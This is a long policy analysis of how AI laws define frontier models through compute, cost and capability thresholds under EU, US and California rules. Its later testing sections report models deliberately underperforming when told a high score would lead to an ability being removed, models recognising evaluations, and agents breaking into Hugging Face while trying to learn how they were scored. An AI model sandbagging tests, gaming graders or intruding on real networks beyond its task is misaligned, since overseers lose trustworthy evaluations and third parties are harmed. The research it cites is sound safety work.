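Pistillo and Villalobos examine four kinds of method. They wrote while President Biden's executive order was still in force, and compared it with the EU AI Act and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Lawmakers have since closed some of the gaps Pistillo and Villalobos found. The last column of the table shows where each method stands under the EU act and the newer American laws and bills.

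| Method | What the developer does | Reported saving in training compute | What the present rules count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a smaller model | trains an existing model further | none, but splits the work into two runs | both runs |
| Reusing a model, including distillation | trains a new model on an existing one's output or demonstrations | up to about 10× | the new model's training and, in Europe, the writing of the training text, but apparently not the old model's training |
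| Expanding a model | adds untrained parameters to a trained model and trains the larger version | 20 to 76 per cent | probably both stages |
| More compute per answer | lets the finished model reason for longer or try many times | about 100× | nothing |

Ordinary fine-tuning uses less than 1 per cent of the original compute and changes a model's general abilities very little. Pistillo and Villalobos worried that a developer could avoid the compute threshold by calling a second large training run fine-tuning. The executive order did not say whether such a run counted towards the threshold. They proposed counting it once it passed 15 per cent of the original compute, roughly the smallest addition that measurably improves a model overall. The newer laws add later training to the total, so this rule is mostly unnecessary, at least for a developer working on its own model.

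A rule that adds up the compute a developer used in several places does not count compute the developer saved. Suppose a model would need 1.6 × 10^26 operations to train from scratch, and a developer halves that by expanding a smaller model. The full count is 8 × 10^25, below the American line. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the line for expanded models to 5 × 10^25 or even 2 × 10^25. That seems a lot of trouble for a small problem, since even a saving of 76 per cent equals only about 16 months of drift at the threefold rate.

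#### Distillation

Distillation can save far more. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability with about 3 per cent of the compute. Pistillo and Villalobos also describe "kickstarting", in which a trained model demonstrates a task to a new one that can then surpass it, and "reincarnation", which reuses earlier models in reinforcement learning.

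They imagine a developer that trains a teacher model above the compute line, never releases it, and sells only a student model trained below the line. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would still be a frontier developer, since the bill covers anyone who has trained a model that large. But it could apparently release the student without the report required for a frontier model, even though the student is the model the public would use.

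One of their remedies is to cover any student model whose teacher was above the line. The other is to lower the line tenfold for distilled models, to 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in Europe. The first is better because the amount of compute that distillation saves varies too much for a fixed reduction. In one experiment the best distilled models needed 60 per cent less compute than ordinary ones, while in another case the student used a fiftieth of its teacher's compute. Developers now train so widely on text written by other models that a lower line for distilled models might soon apply to nearly all of them.

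Distillation has limits as a way to stay below a compute line, because somebody has to train the teacher model first. Epoch AI points out that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability but does not give access to a higher one. It helps followers more than leaders, unless a leader distils its own largest model.

#### More compute per answer

The last method uses less compute in training and more when the model answers. In one experiment with a mathematics test, making ten times as many attempts at each problem improved the results as much as using five times the training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer can make up for a hundredfold cut in training compute, with larger savings possible in mathematics and coding. A model trained with 10^24 operations could perform about as well as one trained with 10^26.

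Each answer would also cost hundreds of times more, so Pistillo and Villalobos suspect that the method would not make commercial sense. That is probably true for a company with millions of customers, but cost is less of a barrier to misuse, because someone who wants a single dangerous answer has to pay for only one. A customer may also decide how much to spend on an answer, long after the developer has finished counting training compute. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compares the European act, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary code, and finds that none attaches any duty to compute used after training.

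### What avoidance would look like in the data

Economists look for similar avoidance in tax records. If a higher tax starts at a certain income, and unusually many people report earning just below it, some of them have probably kept their reported income down to avoid the tax. Economists call this surplus bunching.

To run the same test for AI, a researcher would plot models by training compute and look for an unusually high number just below 10^26 and an unusually low number just above. If developers are avoiding the threshold, this pattern should appear only after people expected a law to use that figure. It should not appear at 3 × 10^25, which has no legal meaning, and it should be weaker among developers who don't sell where the law would apply.

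Public data are too rough to reveal a cluster of models just below the line. Suppose ten developers each stop a run at 9 × 10^25, and outside estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Four or five of the ten will appear above the line. Most of the estimates will fall between about 4.5 × 10^25 and 1.8 × 10^26, or between 3 × 10^25 and 2.7 × 10^26 if the typical error is a factor of three. With only a few dozen models in this part of the range, the cluster couldn't be distinguished from chance variation.

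The errors may also be biased, because outsiders sometimes infer a model's training compute from its performance. If a developer found a way to get the performance expected from 2 × 10^26 operations using only 9 × 10^25, the estimate would tend to fall above the line. The method is therefore worst at identifying models that reach frontier capability below the line, which are the ones a regulator would most want to find.

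Regulators can ask developers for their own totals, which should be more precise. But according to Ansari (2026), *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the European, American and British arrangements all relied on figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical check. A surplus in the official data could mean that developers had shortened their training runs or that they had under-reported their compute, as some navies did with the tonnage of their cruisers. Cloud companies' billing records would help to distinguish the two, although they don't cover developers that own their chips. Nvidia's H100 has counters that track operations, but Ansari considers them weak evidence against a dishonest developer because they were built for debugging and are accessible through the chip's firmware.

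The incentive to avoid the American lines also looks weak at present. A run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. A developer that wanted 2 × 10^26 and stopped at half that would give up a better model to avoid publishing a report and reporting incidents. If David Sacks's figure of roughly 10^27 for the leading models is right, the largest companies have not limited their training runs to stay below the lines. Avoidance makes more sense near the European line, where a medium-sized developer with a $14 million run faces duties to test the model, reduce its risks and secure it.

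### Developers on limits

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, objected to compute thresholds in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), arguing that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk. The company has an interest in the rule, and its argument does not explain how it chooses its own training runs.

A discussion at the end of 2026 about a voluntary limit that does not yet exist is more revealing. Pachocki had proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on pre-training loss, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company that pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards.

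Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Anthropic expects laboratories would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning and could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. Lorica gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

So at least one leading developer expects its industry to design models to avoid crossing a threshold defined by loss. A legal compute total that includes reinforcement learning would cover the first of those responses but not the second, because better training methods lower the total.

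### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. This is the best-known case of such a drop in a leading model. Each earlier GPT generation had used about 100 times more training compute than the one before.

Epoch AI gives a commercial explanation. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for everything afterwards. New reinforcement-learning methods then made the later stage much more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on later training. Applying the new methods to a model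 as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and data, and OpenAI was short of time because Anthropic's models were better than its own at coding.

*Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, quotes Epoch AI analyst Josh You making a similar point. He believes OpenAI saw GPT-4.5 as worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and regarded this as "a big disaster".

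The legal dates give little support to a different explanation, that OpenAI limited GPT-5's training compute to stay below a legal threshold. No line at 10^26 was in force in August 2025. President Trump had revoked Biden's order in January, and California's governor did not sign SB 53 until September. OpenAI might have expected a state law at that figure, but Epoch AI's account explains GPT-5's compute without that assumption. The European duties did begin that August, but GPT-5 was probably too large to escape them. The forum estimate that puts DeepSeek's model at 3 × 10^24 also puts GPT-4.5 at 100 to 200 times that, or 3 to 6 × 10^26. If GPT-5 used about a tenth as much as GPT-4.5, it was still several times over the European line.

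By the same rough arithmetic, GPT-5 fell below 10^26, so a test for bunching would have counted it as suspicious. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an article in a newsletter on AI policy, observes that compute is a cost, and businesses like to reduce costs. A compute line gives them one more reason to do what they were already doing. Nobody would have shortened the case of the .510 DTC cartridge by an eighth of an inch without a ban, but almost any developer would train a model with less compute if it could, so it is generally hard to tell whether a model is below the line because of the line.

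OpenAI's loss figures suggest how far a leading developer can go without much improvement in pre-training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time must have come from later training and reasoning. Pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Epoch AI had predicted that OpenAI would return to larger runs once it had learned to scale the new methods.

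### The critics and the first filter

Critics raised most of these points before the current laws existed. In 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between training compute and risk was neither stable nor consistent, and that compute lines ignored much of what makes a model capable. Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos, added that the European line would encourage developers to optimise models to fall under it without making them less dangerous. Reasoning models, which arrived a few months after Hooker's paper, supported her argument because their gains barely show up in total training compute. Wachter's prediction is plausible, but GPT-5 suggests that such optimisation is hard to distinguish from ordinary cost-saving.

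*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) raises a different objection, that many dangerous systems never needed much compute. Ukraine's military uses modest chips to run models with only millions of parameters, about a thousandth of the size of the smallest large language models. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, is for training models to pick out the radar and missile components of American and allied destroyers. Gupta and Reddie conclude that governments have tightened controls around the largest models but left other routes to a weapon open.

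They are right about these systems, but a better compute line would not help. A line low enough to catch a targeting model with a few million parameters would also catch a great many harmless programs, including students' projects. Their examples justify other rules for military and specialised systems. The examples count against a compute line only if its supporters present it as a general control on AI weapons, which Gupta and Reddie believe American officials came close to doing.

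The usual defence of compute thresholds is that compute is only a first filter. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call it the most suitable measure currently available for identifying general-purpose models that deserve further scrutiny. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that a compute threshold spares most developers from regulation altogether. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* accepts that better algorithms will make any fixed threshold less effective, so it calls for a way to update the figure.

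This answers only half of the criticism. Closer examination can release a harmless model that the filter catches, but nobody examines a dangerous model that the filter misses, and both drift and design produce misses. The European Commission can reduce this problem by designating a model below the line, if it learns of the model. The American laws give officials no similar power.

A stronger defence is that the line gives early warning. A dangerous ability will probably appear first in a model from one of the companies with the most compute, although GPT-5 shows that the most capable model need not be the largest. Regulators can then learn what the ability looks like while few people have it. They may not have long, because Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* predicts that any frontier ability will be widely available in open models in less than a year.

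If a legislature kept updating the line to cover the same level of ability, it would cover more and more small developers. At the threefold rate, it would have to cut a line of 10^26 to about 10^25 within 2.1 years and to 10^24 within 4.2. When Pistillo and Villalobos counted at the end of 2024, fewer than 20 organisations had trained a model above 10^25 and fewer than 40 above 10^24, and those numbers rise each year as computing gets cheaper. Leaving the line in place would instead let increasingly capable models through. The FRONTIER Act, which allows officials only to raise the line, accepts this second problem.

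### Tests on the company

One fix is to regulate large developers instead of large training runs. If a company spends billions of dollars a year on AI, the law could cover all its most capable models, however little compute each one took. Distillation, expansion and better training methods would no longer affect whether the law applies.

Companies also have less reason to avoid such a test. Hyperdimensional compares it with the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 American law that regulates banks differently by size. Economists have documented many bad incentives created by that law, but firms generally want to grow, and a company will rarely turn away revenue to escape an audit. It could divide itself into smaller firms on paper, which is why the FRONTIER Act counts affiliates together.

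A test on the company becomes less effective as the compute needed to match a given model falls. At the threefold rate, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute can match today's leading model in about two years, and at the tenfold rate in one. Such a company may have little revenue, so the test can miss dangerous capabilities once many other companies can afford to build models that have them. The test is better suited to new dangers, which the biggest spenders will probably encounter first, than to old ones that have spread.

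Most American laws and bills do not fully adopt this fix, because they require developers to meet a money test as well as a compute test. This protects small developers but still leaves out a rich company's efficient model if it falls below the compute line. To cover that model, the law would have to apply when either test is met, or drop the compute test for companies above a certain size.

### Duties on use

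The other fix is to impose duties based on the compute people use after training. This would at least cover the one method in the table that no current rule counts. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest converting unusually heavy use into an equivalent amount of training compute and adding it to the total. They admit this would be hard to enforce in mathematics and coding, where heavy use can replace so much training that hundreds of small models might cross the threshold.

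Ansari instead looks at what the companies that run models could monitor, verify or block, and rates twenty mechanisms for doing so. The basic technology for fifteen of them is already in commercial use. A cloud provider, for example, could check who its customers are and keep records of unusually large jobs. Overseeing the use of models would be harder than checking who rents chips for training, because a training run is one long job for an identifiable customer, while use consists of vast numbers of small requests, many sent by other programs. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy in a way that recording a training run does not.

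The ratings are one researcher's judgment, although a second rater gave the same rating for five of the seven mechanisms they checked. The ratings also depend on the provider being honest and the user not having great resources. Ansari finds no mechanism adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards built into the model. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, anyone with enough chips can run it without a provider, so duties on providers would not affect those users.

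## Can a law define AI models by what they can do?

A law can define AI models by what they can do, but someone then has to test each model, and the result depends heavily on how they test it. A capability threshold would cover an efficient model even if its training took little compute, much as the federal definition of a machine gun covers guns that fire new cartridges. American officials and lawmakers have written several such definitions since 2023, but none by itself has yet placed a binding duty on a developer. The European Union can already designate a model by its capabilities. AI companies have gone further and use written capability thresholds to decide which safeguards their own models need.

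### The order of 2023 and its placeholder

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, defined a "dual-use foundation model" in two ways. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, quotes both definitions. The first covered any model that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit, high levels of performance" on tasks that seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across many targets, and evading human control through deception.

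A model met this definition even if its developer had added safeguards to keep users away from the dangerous abilities. This was sensible because users often find ways around safeguards. Besides dangerous abilities, the definition also required training on broad data and "at least tens of billions of parameters", so it left out small specialist models such as MegaSyn, the drug-discovery model that proposed chemical weapons.

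Developers could not apply the phrase "high levels of performance" without knowing which tasks counted, what level qualified as high, and who would judge. The order therefore told the Commerce Department to write technical conditions. Until it did, an interim rule covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences, such as DNA.

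The department had not finished a replacement when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Until then, who had to report depended on the compute figure, although the order defined the models that worried the government by their capabilities.

### California's two versions

SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, originally included a capability test, which was later removed. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model that "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" to one trained with that much compute in 2024, judged by commonly used benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models.

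The final version replaced this second test with a cost test, so a model was covered only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A state agency could have changed the compute figure from 2027, but not the cost figure.

*Legal Considerations* points out that the two tests had opposite effects on how many models were covered. A model could qualify by meeting the capability test instead of the compute threshold, so more models were covered as methods improved. The cost test was an additional requirement, so it would have excluded more models as computing got cheaper.

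Suppose a developer trains a model in late 2026 with 2 × 10^25 operations, for about $28 million. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, this model should be at least as good as a 10^26 model of 2024. The May text would have covered it, but the final text would not, because the model falls below both the compute and cost thresholds.

However, the May text would have required a developer to compare its model with a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations, which perhaps nobody had built. According to *Legal Considerations*, the most capable models of the time had been trained with 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer. The comparison would also have become harder each year, as newer models got nearly full marks on 2024 benchmarks. A legislature could avoid the first problem by naming an existing model as the standard, but not the second.

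### Designation in Europe

In Europe, training compute above 10^25 operations creates only a presumption of systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists the criteria the Commission must consider. The list, as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, starts with the number of parameters, the size or quality of the data, and the training compute. Later criteria cover benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

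European Commission guidance says that a model's autonomy or its use of tools can be decisive. But the annex sets no capability threshold and does not weight its criteria. It resembles the scorecard that American officials used for imported handguns, except that it assigns no points. The Commission is therefore free to respond to a new kind of model, but a developer whose model was trained with fewer than 10^25 floating-point operations has little basis for predicting whether the Commission will designate it.

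It is unclear whether the Commission has ever used this power. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes developers notifying officials and discussing compliance with them, but doesn't mention designation. Designation was apparently not a priority early in the year. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported on an internal document that listed the designation criteria among the work the Commission would postpone.

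From 2 August 2026, the Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, and can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. A developer whose model the Commission designates can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

### A classified threshold

The current White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026), tells several agencies to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, then decides the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not include a compute figure or describe the dangerous capability.

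The scheme is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model falls in the category. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to selected partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

The order does not define the models it covers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, expects the meaning of "advanced cyber capabilities" to emerge during the classified process. The agencies had until the start of August to finish. That month, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish the result. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said the public still did not know which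 models were covered.

Secrecy makes a limit harder to design around, and it keeps developers from training a model on the test questions. Nvidia could design the H20 to fall 32 points below a limit because that limit was public. But a developer that asks about several versions of a model will still learn roughly where a secret limit is. Secrecy also leaves newcomers outside the process with no information about the limit, and it prevents Congress and the public from checking whether officials treat rival companies alike.

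Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests classified but publishing a simpler screen, based on compute or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. This would preserve most of the advantage of a public threshold, since companies would know when to come forward. What happened after that would depend on the classified tests.

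Companies may have little choice about taking part. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, and it waited until July for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is therefore voluntary in name only. The group, a firm critic of the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Even so, a company that had seen a rival lose two products would have good reason to think it had to comply with a government request.

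### Senator Warner's bill

The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S.5061) would make access compulsory. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July. It covers a model, or a system of several models, that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, economic security, or public health or safety.

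The developer would have to give the NSA a working copy, including the model's parameters, at least 21 days before release. A developer that failed to do so would have a week to withdraw the model and hand over a copy before facing a penalty of at least $100,000 a day. The NSA could give advice but could not block the release.

The bill leaves the tests to a new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, whose members would come from government agencies, AI companies and outside research. The Board would develop a way to determine which capabilities count as "high levels of performance", and would reassess it periodically. Congress would describe the danger once, and specialists could replace outdated tests without a new law. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials can only raise the compute threshold, so they could not lower it if models trained with less compute became dangerous.

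The timetable is less carefully drafted. The law requires a public registry of frontier models within 90 days of enactment but gives the Board until day 120 to hold its first meeting. Developers might therefore have to decide whether to register before anyone has agreed on a test.

Under the bill, a developer can contest the need to register, but King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) points out that there is no process for disputes over test results. The law firm also finds nothing in the bill about what happens if the NSA is still testing after 21 days.

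A court might have to decide what "high levels" means. *Legal Considerations* describes a similar dispute over an even plainer phrase. In 2010 the Energy Department decided that a "small electric motor" could have up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything over 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. The court found the law ambiguous and accepted the department's reading because it was reasonable. Since the 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, a court would choose between the readings itself. S.5061 expressly tasks the Board with determining which capabilities count, which should help in court, but the definition of a frontier model does not refer to the Board's tests.

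More detailed wording would only partly help. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill from June, describes capabilities that could "materially enable or accelerate offensive cyber operations" against important software or infrastructure. A developer would know from this which capabilities to look for, but someone would still have to decide how much help is material.

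### How much modification counts?

Warner's phrase is close to the wording of Biden's order, and both resemble the gun law, which covers a weapon that an owner could turn into a machine gun.

| Text | Operative words | Limit on the work involved |
|---|---|---|
| Federal definition of a machine gun | "can be readily restored to shoot" | the work must be ready, and ATF took "restored" to mean the gun had fired automatically before |
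| Executive Order 14110 | "could be easily modified to exhibit" | the work must be easy |
| S.5061 | "could be modified to exhibit" | none |

"Readily" is vague, but it lets a court consider how hard the conversion is. S.5061 has no such qualifier, and almost any general-purpose model could become dangerous with enough further training, including one that a university trained for teaching. A court would probably read some limit into the bill's wording, but developers could not know in advance what that limit would be.

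The bill avoids the difficulty that ATF had with the KG-9 pistol, which had never fired automatically and so could not be "restored", because a model can be "modified" to do something it has never done. Covering such modifications matters more for AI than for guns because, while converting a pistol produces one machine gun, a person who modifies a published model can post the new version for everyone to copy.

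Congress could replace the missing adverb with a number. The law might cover a model if a skilled team could bring it up to the dangerous level with less than 1 per cent of its original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that would be 10^23, or about $140,000 of chips rented at $2 an hour each. This would bring a compute figure back into the law but put it to better use, since it would measure how much compute someone would need to make the model dangerous. Testers would have to attempt the modification to find out whether a model fell below the limit.

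### How companies set capability thresholds

In their frameworks, AI companies start with a harm and ask how someone could cause it and what stops most people from doing so now. They then describe the model ability that would remove that obstacle, choose tests for that ability, and decide which safeguards a model needs if it passes them.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model was "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. A High model needed safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needed them during development.

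In cybersecurity, the concern is that a model could replace the scarce, skilled team an attacker normally needs to break into a well-defended network. Under OpenAI's 2025 wording, a model reaches the "Critical" level if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

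Testers can't let a model attack real power companies, so they use a cyber range, a simulated network with its own machines, accounts and defences. They give the model a goal and a way to run commands, then record how far it gets.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published the results of such a test on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The two OpenAI models took over the simulated company's network without help in every run the institute completed. The network was hardened, with no deliberately planted way in, and both models did original security research to get through. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

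The institute concluded that the result supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. The result fits the second part of the 2025 wording well, since the models carried out a whole attack on a hardened target by themselves. It is weaker evidence for the first part, which concerns many real systems. The range had no defenders trying to stop the attack, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended.

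Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Forlini reports that OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had hacked into the AI model host Hugging Face, and that Anthropic later confirmed three such incidents of its own. These were real networks whose owners had not agreed to a test.

Company thresholds already have some legal force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and to explain in them how they identify dangerous capabilities. The state thus enforces a capability threshold that the company wrote. A company can choose a lenient threshold or change a strict one, although it must publish and justify the change.

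### How much can a test settle?

A model's score depends on how the tester sets it up. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) examined additions such as tools, better prompts and programs that let a model work in steps. Most of these improved results on the relevant tests more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have. A tester who doesn't use these additions could score a dangerous model well below a capability threshold.

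A model's measured capability also depends on the testing budget. In the British test, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. If about half the runs cost more than that, a tester who stopped every run at $168 would have seen the model succeed only about half the time. The model would then have met a 60 per cent pass mark with the budget used in the test, but not with a limit of $168. A law that sets a capability threshold therefore also has to specify the tools and the budget, or let someone choose them.

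A failed test is harder to interpret than a successful one. Suppose a model can break into a network in one attempt out of twenty. A tester who makes ten attempts has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no success at all:

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

An attacker who can make a hundred attempts has a better than 99 per cent chance of getting in at least once. The tester's report would be accurate but a poor guide to the danger.

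Even when every test task is fair, chance can put a model near a legal threshold on the wrong side of it. Suppose a law covers any model that completes at least 50 of 100 test tasks, and a developer has a model that would complete 53 per cent of all such tasks in the long run. The model has roughly a one in four chance of scoring below 50. If the developer can take the test three times with fresh tasks and submit the lowest score, it has a better than even chance of avoiding the law. With 1,000 tasks, the chance of scoring below the threshold on one attempt falls to about 3 per cent, but designing a thousand realistic network attacks would take a great deal of work.

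Anthropic faced this kind of doubt in May 2025. It released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards against helping people make weapons of mass destruction because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its threshold, though it had not determined that it had. A cautious company can choose stricter safeguards when in doubt, but a statute has to say who has the burden of proof. The European presumption puts it on the developer, who must argue that its model is an exception.

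A model may also distort the result by deliberately scoring below a threshold disclosed to it. Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, gave models an arithmetic test and a goal of advancing mathematical research. The models could read a document saying that the developer would remove their arithmetic ability if they scored above 50 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its score to 34 per cent in this case, from 99 per cent when the document instead favoured a high score.

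The setting was contrived and the model old, but newer models are better at recognising tests. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. These evaluations examine how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do, and a model can suspect a test without underperforming on it. Still, testers can no longer assume that a model treats a test like ordinary work.

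Models can also interfere with the scoring. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, which began during a cybersecurity evaluation. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. An agent that can reach the grading system can make its score meaningless, although breaking into that system is itself good evidence of hacking ability.

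Testers can partly counter deliberate underperformance by training the model further. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good demonstrations of the task was often enough to recover the ability. The same method would help testers learn what someone "could modify" a model to do. It requires access to the model's parameters, which S.5061 would provide.

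### Moonshot's weaker hacker

A developer that wants to stay below a capability threshold has to make its model less capable or make it look less capable. In October 2026, the Chinese AI company Moonshot did something close to making its model less capable, though not because of a legal threshold. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse. The score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for the previous Kimi model.

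Whether a law would have rewarded this change depends on its threshold. A threshold of 85 per cent would have taken Kimi out of the regulated category, but at 50 per cent Kimi would have stayed in it, and Moonshot would have given up some of the model's ability without any legal benefit.

A threshold at 85 would arguably have been too generous. The change doubled the new model's failure rate from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but an attacker can try again. If failures were random, at least one of two attempts would succeed about 96 per cent of the time with the weaker version and 99 per cent with the stronger one. If the model instead lost the ability to do the hardest tasks, such as attacks on hardened networks, the danger could fall by much more than the scores suggest. Both cases can produce the same percentage, so a threshold would have to specify which tasks matter.

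Moonshot published the model's parameters on 4 November, so anyone with enough chips can train the missing skills back in. Under the wording "could be modified to exhibit", testers would have to count what the model could do after that training. If the training were cheap, Moonshot's work would not count in the model's favour.

Restoring an ability that a developer has removed might take a lot of work. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of small language models. The models then resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text. Hacking may be harder to remove because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming, and Kimi's score of 81 per cent suggests that most of the skill came from elsewhere. A law that asked testers to restore the ability within a fixed budget would reward developers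 whose changes lasted over those whose changes somebody could undo in an afternoon.

A developer can get under a compute line of 10^26 operations by using a better training method, without losing any dangerous ability, but to get under a well-designed capability line honestly, it has to give up some of the ability that worried the legislature. Britain's exemption for .22 rifles was similar because makers could use it only by selling a much weaker gun.

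### What a law loses by waiting for the model

*Legal Considerations* concludes that capability definitions are a poor way to regulate development because nobody can test a model before it exists, although they can still be used to regulate models between training and release.

Officials may have little warning before a model is released. A developer that has to notify officials at the start of a three-month training run gives them at least three months' warning. S.5061 would give them 21 days before release, and Executive Order 14409 up to 30. In June, the government restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models only after the company had made them available.

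A duty tied to release can also miss harm that happens earlier. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, before a rule on customer access could have applied. A thief can steal a model's parameters as soon as training produces them. Duties to secure a model and contain its agents therefore have to begin during training, when nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do.

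Developers can regain some warning by testing the copies they save during training. Forecasts from earlier models are less reliable. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released broadly in July 2026, would have given little reason to expect that by December two models would beat the British institute's hardest range every time.

*Legal Considerations* also discusses defining frontier models by what regulators do not yet know. Under American chemical law, a manufacturer needs permission to make a "new chemical substance", meaning one that is not on a list kept by the Environmental Protection Agency. An AI model could likewise count as frontier until officials understood it. This would direct attention to surprises, but a model whose dangers were well known would no longer count as frontier, and would need another rule to control it.

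LawAI, the institute that published the paper, recommends compute as an initial filter and calls capability evaluations a promising complement. Under such a law, a developer planning a large training run would have to secure the model and test it, and whether the model needed stronger safeguards before release would depend on the results. A small model with dangerous abilities would still go untested unless officials had a reason to test it, and they might have one only because someone had already used the model in an attack.
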